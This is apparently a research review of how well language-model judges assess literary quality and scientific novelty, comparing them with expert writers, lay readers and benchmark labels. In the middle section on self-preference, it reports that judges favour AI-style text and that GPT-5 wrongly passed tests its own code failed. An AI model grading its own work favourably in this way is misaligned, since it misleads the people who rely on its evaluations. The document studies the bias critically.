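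In one example of such a preference, the judge had to choose between a passage by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, and a machine-written version of the same scene. Ernaux's narrator has dinner in a brightly lit restaurant in Tours, and the details include tasteless white food and a complaint about being treated with contempt. The machine's narrator announces that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me", and that a pot of yogurt embodied it.

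The judge preferred the machine's passage, calling it tighter and smoother, praising its emotional depth, and faulting Ernaux's descriptions as literal. Ernaux is known for deliberately flat prose, so "literal" arguably describes her method. The sentence about social class spells out what the scene could have implied, and trained editors tend to cut such sentences. The example is persuasive, but nobody rated the two passages, so the "right" answer depends on Ernaux's reputation. Every pair in the two datasets that assume the author's text is better depends on the author's reputation in the same way.

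The trained judge averaged 74.3% across the five datasets but clearly beat o3 on only two of them. One consists of edited paragraphs from the same collection as the judge's training data. The other pairs text by human authors with machine-written text, and Pangram got every pair right without any training in literary quality. Without that dataset, the trained judge averages about 68% and o3 about 63%. On users' votes, the trained judge was close to chance, while o3 reached nearly 60%.

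Even so, training on the edits clearly helped the judge. On the edited paragraphs, GPT-4o and o3 did worse than chance, tending to prefer the versions that professional writers ranked lower. The trained judge agreed with the writers on 72.6% of those pairs. Pangram, which detects machine prose, scored 56.5%, which suggests that detection alone would not have been enough. In a separate test with new drafts, professional writers agreed with the trained judge's preferences 66% of the time, which is probably a better guide to its accuracy on fresh work than the 74.3%.

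The comparison of authors with their imitators is harder to interpret. People wrote both texts, so a judge can't succeed by detecting machine-written prose. But the published paragraph may have been in the language model's training data, whereas the student's imitation was new. An accuracy of 67% could reflect some ability to judge quality, some memorization, or both.

### Trained writers and general readers

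Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked people to compare human and machine prose rather than assuming which was better. Twenty-eight writers from leading MFA programmes and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The same writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited online then chose between human and machine excerpts without knowing who had written them. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

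When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts for quality (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference and values below 1 favour the human excerpts). The general readers preferred the models' excerpts (odds ratio 1.82). The trained writers agreed with one another moderately (kappa 0.41), while the general readers hardly agreed at all (kappa 0.08).

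With a kappa of 0.08, one general reader's choice barely predicts another's, but the group can still have a clear preference. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two readers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.70 for about four trained writers per pair of texts, or about 27 general readers. Researchers could therefore build a stable standard from either group, but the two standards would often favour different texts. The poets and students who rated haiku differed in a similar way.

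The groups also gave different reasons. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report on the same design with 131 lay judges, who mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a text was easier to follow. The experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. The model that ranked Ernaux second gave reasons much closer to the lay judges'. Such a model may suit a developer who wants to predict what most readers will enjoy, but it is a poor substitute for a panel of writers.

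The preferences changed when the researchers fine-tuned a ChatGPT model (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. Trained writers then chose the machine's excerpt for quality about 58% of the time, and general readers about 70%. For fidelity to the author's style, the figures were 74% and 80%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon similarly found that experts favoured the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning, but the machine's in 62% afterwards.

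Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs of machine authorship. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like Pangram rated an excerpt, the less often trained writers chose it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect, which did not appear among general readers.

The trained writers seem to have objected to recognisable habits of machine prose, since they preferred the machine-written excerpts when the model had been fine-tuned. The experiment can't show whether they disliked those habits as writing or marked a text down because they suspected a machine had written it. They had also written the competing human excerpts, so they may have shared a taste for the kind of prose MFA programmes teach.

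The model beat emerging writers at imitating established authors, in short excerpts whose content the prompt specified in detail. This does not show that a model can outwrite Ernaux, and because the task rewarded closeness to an existing style, the result is weak evidence about originality. But it does undermine any benchmark that labels the human text as better by default. On such excerpts, a trained judge that relies on spotting machine prose would lose its main clue, and the benchmark's labels would often be wrong.

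### Votes on human stories

When all the stories being compared are written by humans, a judge can't use human or AI authorship as a clue. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts and vote for the stories they like. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories written for the same prompt, and the story with more votes counts as the right answer.

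Raw vote counts are a poor standard because older posts have had more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues kept a pair of stories only if the one with more votes was posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar vote totals. The story with more votes was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they also removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

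This filtering made a large difference. A small judge trained on pairs chosen without regard to posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test, even with far more data. Another, trained without the length correction, reached 70% but mostly picked the longer story.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge, at 73%. The best trained judges reached 78% after learning from 43,827 other pairs of stories. One type of trained judge scores each story separately, and training adjusts the scores so that the difference between them predicts which story won. Under the Bradley–Terry model it uses, the probability that story A beats story B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. If A scores 1 point higher than B, it has a 73% chance of winning.

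The votes came from people who enjoy a particular forum. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, the winners often had an unexpected twist, clever wordplay or surprising humour. These can be literary virtues, but they also entertain people scrolling through a page of very short stories. Early votes may also attract more votes, which the posting-time filter only partly corrects. The 78% is good evidence that a model can learn this audience's taste, but we can't infer from it whether professional writers would pick the same stories.

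### Machine-written texts without obvious errors

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes a different set of clues. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of model-written texts in genres from poetry to advertising. An automatic filter discarded texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. After eight hours of training, eleven evaluators from a professional annotation service scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

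Fourteen off-the-shelf language models used as judges averaged 53.9% accuracy. Ying and colleagues describe this as indistinguishable from guessing, but scores varied widely between models. In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, both far above chance on 1,200 pairs, while o3 got 48.1%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better overall than the others.

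The trained judges varied even more. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8% in English. Four reward models that give a score without reasoning averaged 52.7%. (Two of these have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error.) Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative work requires explicit reasoning. But two other reasoning reward models reached only 56.8% and 62.5%, and in LitBench a trained judge fell to 72% when it had to reason first. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's high score seems more likely to come from something about its training than from reasoning in general.

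They also report that individual judges' accuracy varies widely between genres. For example, the reward model AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry (2 of 11 correct) and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing (8 of 13). With so few items, results for the smallest genres can't support much of a conclusion.

### What the percentages can be compared with

The benchmarks differ too much for scores of 53.9%, 73% and 74% to show that judges are bad at one kind of writing and decent at another. LitBench pairs stories by different people, pools votes from many readers, and requires a minimum gap between the vote totals. WritingPreferenceBench uses only model-written stories that have passed an error filter, and only three evaluators judged each text. Judges should find LitBench easier even if their taste is equally good on both. The 73% is also the best judge's score, while the 53.9% is an average over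 fourteen judges.

The figures for trained judges are not comparable either. LitBench trained its judges on votes from the same forum that supplied its test. The Writing Quality judge was trained on edits and then tested against several different standards. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B had no special training on WritingPreferenceBench, which makes its 81.8% more surprising. The safest comparisons are between judges tested on the same pairs.

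A judge can also be compared with how often people agree with each other. If readers choose each text about half the time, a kappa of 0.41 means that two trained writers pick the same text in roughly 70% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers do so in 54%. A judge that matched a single general reader 54% of the time would therefore agree with that reader as often as another general reader does.

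Newer judges have not obviously solved the problem. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on 526 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% without a rubric and 57.2% with one. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 59.1% and 58.4% without a rubric. The best result, 63.9%, came from Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller model. Stronger models have appeared since and may score higher, but these results give little reason to expect that general capability alone improves literary judgement.

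The order of the two texts also affected some judges much more than others. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. In 62% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position both times, and so preferred a different text each time. GPT-5.2 did this in 46% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 in only 10.6%, yet Kimi's accuracy was just 55.9%.

A judge that contradicts itself in this way is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50% on that pair. Assuming each judge nearly always gave a usable answer, we can therefore estimate its accuracy on the other pairs from its overall score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on about 72% of the pairs where its choice stayed the same after the swap, compared with about 55% for GPT-5.2 and 57% for Kimi-K2.6. Discarding the contradictory verdicts would make DeepSeek much more accurate on the 38% of pairs that remained, but would barely improve the accuracy of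 the other two.

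## Do model judges reward familiar writing?

Language models learn by predicting text, so many people suspect that, as judges, they give the highest marks to text that is easy for them to predict. A judge with this bias would penalise the departures from existing work that make writing original. The judge that preferred a machine's restaurant scene to Annie Ernaux's is consistent with this suspicion.

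People often run three different claims together here:

- Judges prefer their own text: a model favours its own writing more than other models do.
- Judges prefer predictable text, whoever wrote it.
- Judges prefer the general style of AI, including text by unrelated models.

The claims overlap, because a model's own text is easy for it to predict and most AI assistants write in similar ways. But the remedies differ. If a judge favours only its own text, a developer can use a judge from another company, but that won't help if all judges favour AI style. A preference for predictable text would distort even a contest among human writers.

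### Surprise per token

Researchers measure how predictable a text is by running it through a language model one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The surprise at each token, measured in nats, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that token based on the text before it.

In the sentence "Her heart skipped a beat", a model that has read "Her heart" might give "skipped" a probability of 0.2, then "a" 0.9 and "beat" 0.95. The surprises are 1.61, 0.11 and 0.05, an average of 0.59 nats per token. If the last word is "grade" instead, with a probability of 0.001, its surprise is 6.91 and the average rises to 2.87. Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise. It is 1.8 for the first sentence and 17.7 for the second.

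High surprise is a poor measure of originality on its own because it can come from wit, a mistake or noise. "Her heart skipped a grade" could be a decent joke about a precocious child in love, while "her heart skipped a lamp" is probably nonsense, but the two might be equally surprising to a model.

### Judges and their own text

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 write news summaries and then choose between them. The models disproportionately favoured their own, and GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 better or worse at recognising their own summaries, their preference for those summaries rose or fell too. This suggested that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

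Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation, that self-preference is mostly a preference for predictable text. They had eight models choose between chatbot answers and compared the choices with human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when people preferred the rival's, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Most of the models whose probabilities the researchers could obtain favoured low-perplexity answers, those the model found more predictable, more strongly than people did. This preference was about as strong for answers the models had not written as for their own. But the researchers could not obtain GPT-4's probabilities, so they did not test the explanation on the model with the strongest bias.

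Neither study ruled out the possibility that a judge sometimes picks its own inferior answer because it can't identify the better one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They measured how strongly a judge favoured its own answer when a rival's was better, then repeated the comparison with the judge's answer replaced by another model's, also worse than the rival's. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control.

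Their rerun of the summary test found no excess self-preference. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49% chance of being better, 18 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. That result is based on 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior. Some larger models did show an excess on other tasks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers to general-knowledge questions 19 points more than it favoured other models' wrong answers.

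Self-preference can be much stronger in checkable work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked judges whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for code by unrelated models. GPT-5's failures tend to be harder to spot, but this explains only part of the gap. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, GPT-5 was still more than five times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's.

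This need not be favouritism, because a model that misreads a problem when writing code may misread it in the same way when judging the code. A judge has fewer chances to repeat an earlier error with a poem, so the figures for code probably overstate the problem for creative writing.

*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about prose. It had models choose between two products or two papers, one described by a person and the other by a model. The later published version added film summaries and used five models as both writers and judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used that version's data to separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for model-written text in general.

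For products, the judges chose their own descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, a judge's own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points over other models' text (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The judges' shared preference for model-written text was far larger. The five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, depending on the judge, while people did so 36% of the time.

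Product descriptions are advertising copy, and the models are now old. The first version of Laurito and colleagues' paper reported that research assistants also chose GPT-4's paper abstracts about 60% of the time, so the judges' preference for those abstracts may have been partly justified. Still, the grid is good evidence that judges can share a preference for AI style with little or no extra preference for their own text.

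Style also seems to account for part of what self-preference there is. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers influences self-preference, and Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style cut it by a third to a half.

The models' shared taste isn't a preference for AI authors either. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared how 13 models and 556 people judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with and without authorship labels. Labels shifted the models' preferences towards text marked as human by 34.3 percentage points, and people's by 13.7. A model judge may therefore favour AI prose when it is unlabelled but rate the same prose lower when it is labelled as AI.

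### Full marks for every AI story

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested whether model judges favor AI style in fiction. They collected 100 stories by people from a Reddit writing forum and 20 from each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An off-the-shelf judge, Llama-3.3-70B, scored all 200 stories from 1 to 5 on eleven dimensions, each in a separate session. Human raters scored the same dimensions, and neither they nor the judge knew who wrote each story.

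| Dimension | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge gave every AI story full marks for originality, so its scores did not show which of them were more original. It also scored AI stories significantly higher on all eleven dimensions. The human raters found a significant difference on only two, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the AI stories.

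Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so the result is better evidence of a preference for AI-style writing. The result comes from a single judge model, which was far from the strongest available in 2026. The scoring prompt may also have contributed to the perfect scores, since it reserved a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality and did not tell the judge to use the whole scale. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found a judge that was too harsh, recognising only 3 of 150 creative story plots.

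The human ratings are a weak standard too. The 115 raters were academics, students and others, not literary experts. About 91% were native Italian speakers, and they could read machine translations of the stories. Each story received only 2.2 ratings on average. Given the standard errors, the raters' true preference for the AI stories on originality could be as large as 0.3 points, about the same as the judge's. The novelty ratings are firmer evidence, because the judge's gap was 0.70 points and the raters' was only 0.15.

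The researchers also calculated each story's average surprise per token under Llama, a measure of how unpredictable the text was to the model. Llama's originality and novelty scores fell as surprise rose. This may not reflect a preference for predictable text, because much of the pattern could come from the difference between the two groups of stories. If the AI stories were more predictable and all received a 5, the correlation between surprise and score would be negative even if predictability had no effect on the scores.

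Among the AI stories alone, the relationship nearly disappeared. Among the human stories, the judge gave less predictable work lower scores, but so did people, especially for fluency and effectiveness. Amateur stories contain typos and clumsy sentences, which make a text both harder to predict and worse. The judge's lower scores may just reflect these flaws.

### A judge's taste before and after post-training

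Post-training turns a raw language model into an assistant, and it tends to make the model's writing more uniform. One suspected cause is that the human preference data used in training favour familiar text. If post-training also made the model score predictable writing higher when used as a judge, its scores would favour the uniformity that training had produced.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of open 7-billion-parameter models. Both families have public versions from several stages of training: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained on pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 also has a final version trained on tasks with checkable answers. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts.

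The writing became more predictable after training. When scored by a base model from the other family, stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than stories from the base version, and those from the trained Zephyr versions were 24% to 25% less surprising.

Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers didn't ask it to write a verdict, since base models follow instructions badly. They read off the probability it gave to answering "A" or "B", and averaged over both orders of the stories. They then fitted this equation for each judge:

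p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

Here p is the probability of picking the first story, and each difference is the first story's value minus the second's. Including length keeps b from reflecting a preference for longer stories. A negative b means the judge tends to pick the more predictable story. For example, with b = −0.069, a story that is 0.4 nats per token more predictable than the other is about 2.8 percentage points more likely to be picked.

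The table shows b when the judge was asked which story is better. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which the judge preferred a story to a copy of it with the words shuffled.

| Judge | b | Intact story chosen as "better" | Intact story chosen as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, after example answers | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
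| OLMo-2, final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after example answers | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, after preference training | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Post-training barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. On an average pair, OLMo-2's preference grew by about half a percentage point, and Zephyr's shrank.

Stories written for the same prompt resemble one another, so the 200 pairs give less precise estimates than 200 independent pairs would. To account for this, Nik Khah and Bahreini repeatedly drew ten prompts at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation each time. The upper bound on how much any judge's lean grew was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs with a wide gap in surprise. OLMo-2's base version already leaned towards predictable stories by about 2.5 points, so the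 data don't rule out that training doubled this lean. Ten prompts may also be too few for these bounds to be reliable.

Another problem with the sign of b is that each pair compared stories from different training stages, and the more predictable story usually came from the later stage. When the researchers controlled for stage, the trained OLMo-2 judges' estimates moved close to zero, and some became positive. The study is decent evidence that post-training did not give these small judges a strong new preference for predictable text. It provides little evidence about preferences that models acquire before post-training, and none about how they compare human with AI writing, because AI wrote all the stories.

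### When "creative" means scrambled

The scrambled copies were meant as a basic competence check, with a pass mark of 80%. Every judge passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed but all five trained judges failed. Most of the trained judges tended to answer "A" whichever text came first, and scored near 50%. The Zephyr version trained on example answers did worse, choosing the scrambled words over the story 87% of the time.

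(The question about quality contained a mistake, "the more better response". The researchers repeated the check with correct grammar on two judges, and both still passed.)

Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that the Zephyr judge treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. This is the opposite of rewarding familiar writing. Larger models would probably pass such an easy check, but the result shows how much a verdict can depend on one word in the question. Anyone planning to use a small judge can easily test it with a few scrambled texts.

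The researchers then tried to build a cleaner test, with pairs of stories from one model that differed in predictability but not in quality. They couldn't do it:

- Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable.
- Raising the temperature did, but some of the stories fell apart. In one, a river missing from a map is actually on the map, then hasn't existed for centuries, then must have been erased.
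- Picking the least predictable of its ordinary stories gave a smaller difference, and two of the four that the researchers read closely had serious breaks in logic.

The two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs, before they knew which one it was, so a model judge that also prefers the more predictable story could be right.

### New word sequences and expert readers

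Professional writers can separate unusual writing from good writing more directly. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers read passages of fiction closely and made 8,618 judgements about individual expressions. In the main set, half the passages came from *The New Yorker* and half from open models. The writers said whether each expression made sense by itself, whether it fitted its context and whether it was novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

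Saakyan and colleagues compared these judgements with word-sequence novelty, which measures how rare an expression's sequences of words are in a collection of trillions of tokens. Rarer expressions were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of the judgements on the rarest quarter were not "creative". That figure is high partly because the writers called only about 7% of all expressions novel, but the measure is still wrong too often to replace an expert.

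One writer found "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" vivid and foreboding, though it consists of common word sequences. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" is very rare, but at least one writer thought it didn't fit its context. The open models' rarer expressions were less likely to fit their context, while human writing showed no such trend.

Perplexity does no better as a measure of creative writing in general. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) found almost no consistent relationship between the perplexity of models' writing and their positions in a creative-writing ranking based on users' votes.

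Model judges came closer to the professional writers. Saakyan and colleagues asked the models to find the expressions that the writers had called novel, and scored them with F1, which combines the share of a judge's picks that match the writers' with the share of the writers' picks that the judge finds. A perfect score is 100, but no judge could reach it because the writers' tastes differed. GPT-5 scored about 41, against 9.6 for random picks. It scored lower at finding expressions that didn't fit their context, with 13.5 against 2.3 for random picks.

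The researchers also tested GPT-5 on new pairs of passages by trained writers and language models imitating famous authors. Experts tended to prefer the passage in which GPT-5 found more novel expressions per word. GPT-5 could apparently identify fresh phrasing, which should have been difficult for a judge that simply rewarded familiar text. It was much worse at identifying phrases that failed, and its count of ill-fitting expressions did not predict the experts' choices.

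### What remains of the suspicion

The best-supported claim is that model judges favour the general style of AI writing. Five judges favoured it in product descriptions, and Llama favoured it in stories by models from five other companies. This is a serious problem when people compete with machines, and using a judge from a different company is unlikely to remove it. For prose, the evidence that judges strongly favour their own text in particular is now weak.

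It is still unclear whether model judges reward predictability itself, because less predictable texts have also tended to be worse or to have different authors. A better experiment would use human-written stories that a panel of experts had rated equally good but that differed widely in surprise per token. If judges still ranked the more predictable stories higher, quality could not explain the preference.

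## Judging whether a research question is new

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) had model judges and experts compare research questions from published papers with questions written by GPT-5.5. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers. The model judges and experts disagreed sharply, even though a research question is usually a single sentence, which leaves little room for prose style to sway a judge, and anyone can check whether it is new by searching earlier papers.

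### Where the questions came from

Papers often leave their research questions implicit, so Sinhahajari and colleagues had language models reconstruct them. They started with about 200,000 papers from January 2025 to April 2026, took the most-cited tenth of each subfield, and kept only those that had appeared in a journal or at a conference. The reconstruction had four steps:

1. One model picked out the earlier works that had inspired the paper or competed with it.
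2. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed the paper's main idea and contributions.
3. A smaller Gemini model identified the gaps in the earlier works that the paper tried to fill.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the gaps and contributions into one to four questions.

Human checkers read 50 of the questions and agreed in every case that the paper really did address the question.

Six models, including GPT-5.5, then read the same earlier works, listed gaps in them and wrote five questions of their own. Their questions rarely matched the authors' question. On a scale where 1 means the same topic but a different question and 3 means a paraphrase, the closest of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.33. The same papers can lead to many good questions, so a low score isn't a failure.

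### Scoring alone and side by side

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored each question from 0 to 3 for originality, for how well it addressed a gap, and for non-obviousness. A question scored 0 for non-obviousness if any reader would propose it as the next experiment, and 3 if it took an angle that nothing in the earlier works hinted at. The judges had to compare the question only with those works and ignore any other knowledge of the field.

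In one set-up the judge saw each question alone. In the other it saw the authors' question together with a model's five. The researchers then compared the authors' score with the highest of the five. These are the results for GPT-5.5 on non-obviousness:

| Judge | Alone: GPT-5.5 wins | Alone: tie | Side by side: GPT-5.5 wins | Side by side: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 48.4% | 79.3% | 12.4% |
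| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 39.2% |

When the judges saw the questions together, they gave fewer ties, and GPT-5.5's wins rose by about as much as the ties fell. Ties fell sharply with Gemini as the judge, but only by about 10 percentage points with DeepSeek. The authors' question won 7% to 8% of the time in both set-ups. Comparing the questions mainly made the judges more decisive, whereas comparing poems had made model judges more accurate.

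GPT-5.5's win rates are inflated because it had five attempts and the authors had one. A judge that picked one of the six questions at random would choose one of GPT-5.5's five times out of six (83%). Gemini's 79% is therefore weak evidence that it found a typical GPT-5.5 question less obvious than the authors'.

Another rule may have lowered the authors' scores. If a judge considered a question off-topic for the earlier works, it had to score it 0 on everything. This stops a judge from rewarding irrelevant questions, but researchers often carry an idea from one area into another, and a judge could mistake that for a change of subject. When Gemini was the judge, the authors' originality scores varied about twice as much as GPT-5.5's, which is what a number of zeros would produce.

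### Two experts and two model judges

For 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of five questions from GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which. They judged non-obviousness using the same rubric that the model judges used.

| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
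| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

GPT-5.5's best question was selected using model scores, so the model judges' choices partly repeated that selection. This inflates the 82% and the 52%. The experts had no part in the selection, so it can't explain why they tended to make the opposite choice.

But the experts agreed with each other only weakly. They gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, and chance alone would produce about 49%, given how often each expert chose each answer (kappa = 0.21). The second expert's preference for the authors, 28 cases to 19, could easily be luck, so the experts' side of the conflict depends heavily on one person.

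The model judges did even worse. Their kappas were 0.03 to 0.06 with the experts and about 0.09 with each other. They all tended to favour GPT-5.5's questions but hardly agreed on which of those questions deserved it. All these figures are rough because there were only 50 cases.

The reference questions also had an advantage because Gemini wrote them after reading what the papers had achieved, so some contain part of the answer. One asks how a deliberate bias, introduced through a model that scores each reasoning step, can improve accuracy by keeping good draft text that a stricter method would reject. That question contains most of the paper's idea, so it will seem less obvious than one written before anyone has done the research. The experts may also have recognised some questions from well-known papers, even though nobody told them the source.

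### Questions shaped like a research gap

The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions looked like research gaps but were narrow and tied to the earlier papers. In one case, the earlier paper was about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. The authors asked how to build tree search, AlphaZero's method of looking ahead, into the training of language models to give the models feedback on each step of their reasoning. GPT-5.5 asked what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi well under the entering-king rule, which applies when a king reaches the far side of the board. Both experts chose the authors' question, and both model judges chose GPT-5.5's.

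The questions were narrow partly because the prompt required "specific" questions and forbade themes from outside the supplied papers. When the researchers removed these limits, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions. Gemini as a judge gave the new questions lower marks, with the average originality score falling from 2.39 to 1.90.

In 50 new cases, the experts still preferred the authors' questions, by 62% to 24% and 56% to 36%. Gemini chose its own by 50% to 22%, but DeepSeek was now almost evenly split, at 40% to 38%. The experts and models disagreed less with the looser prompt, but the writer had also changed from GPT-5.5 to Gemini, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the prompt.

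Similarity to the source paper did not identify narrow questions when Sinhahajari and colleagues measured it with embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The authors' questions were closer to the earlier papers than the models' questions were. With one embedding method and a single earlier paper, the average similarity was 0.61 for the authors and 0.55 to 0.60 for the models. A filter based on similarity would therefore have flagged the wrong questions. The reason may be that a narrow question adds details that are marginal to the paper, such as a rule of shogi, while a broad one shares its main theme.

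The same model judges gave more sensible results when asked directly how far each question depended on the earlier paper's own method or results. They rated the authors' question as less dependent in 82% and 90% of the 50 original cases. Sinhahajari and colleagues report that these ratings matched the first expert's choices on non-obviousness in 72% and 76% of cases, and conclude that narrowness is closely related to what experts mean by obvious.

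That conclusion is too strong. The first expert and the judges both picked the authors' question most of the time, so they would have matched in 66% and 71% of cases by chance. The judges matched the second expert in 46% and 50% of cases, slightly below chance. Narrowness may explain why the experts favoured the authors' questions overall, but there is little evidence that it predicts their choice in a particular case.

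### Searching the literature

A judge that reads a question and a few papers can't know what everyone else has published. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it, without acknowledgement. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching ideas that a model had deliberately copied.

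The main remedy is to retrieve earlier papers and compare them with each claim. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, illustrate the process with a paper on training language-model agents for long tasks:

1. A model extracts the paper's main task and its claimed contributions, then rewords them as search queries. This paper needed 12.
2. An academic search engine finds related work. It returned 2,328 results, and filters for relevance and duplicates reduced them to 73 papers.
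3. A model compares the claims with the full text of the candidate papers, one paper at a time.
4. For each claim, the model decides whether the earlier paper refutes its novelty, fails to refute it, or leaves the matter unclear. A refutation needs matching quotations from both papers.

A program then checks that the quotations appear in the papers. If it can't verify them, it changes the verdict to "cannot refute". This protects authors from invented precedents, but some real precedents will be missed.

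*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers, points out that a retrieval system supports a claim of novelty whenever it finds no close match, while a verdict of "not novel" requires a specific earlier paper. A search that misses the earlier paper therefore makes an old idea look new. *NoveltyScope* (2026), which presents a more recent retrieval tool, warns that the tool's verdict depends on which papers are in its collection and which claims it selects.

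### Agreement with reviewers

Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result for this approach in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*. They tested a system built on GPT-4.1 on 182 submissions to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The system compared each submission with the 20 most relevant earlier papers it could find. It reached the same conclusion about novelty as human reviewers in 75.3% of comparisons, while human reviewers agreed with one another in 62.8%.

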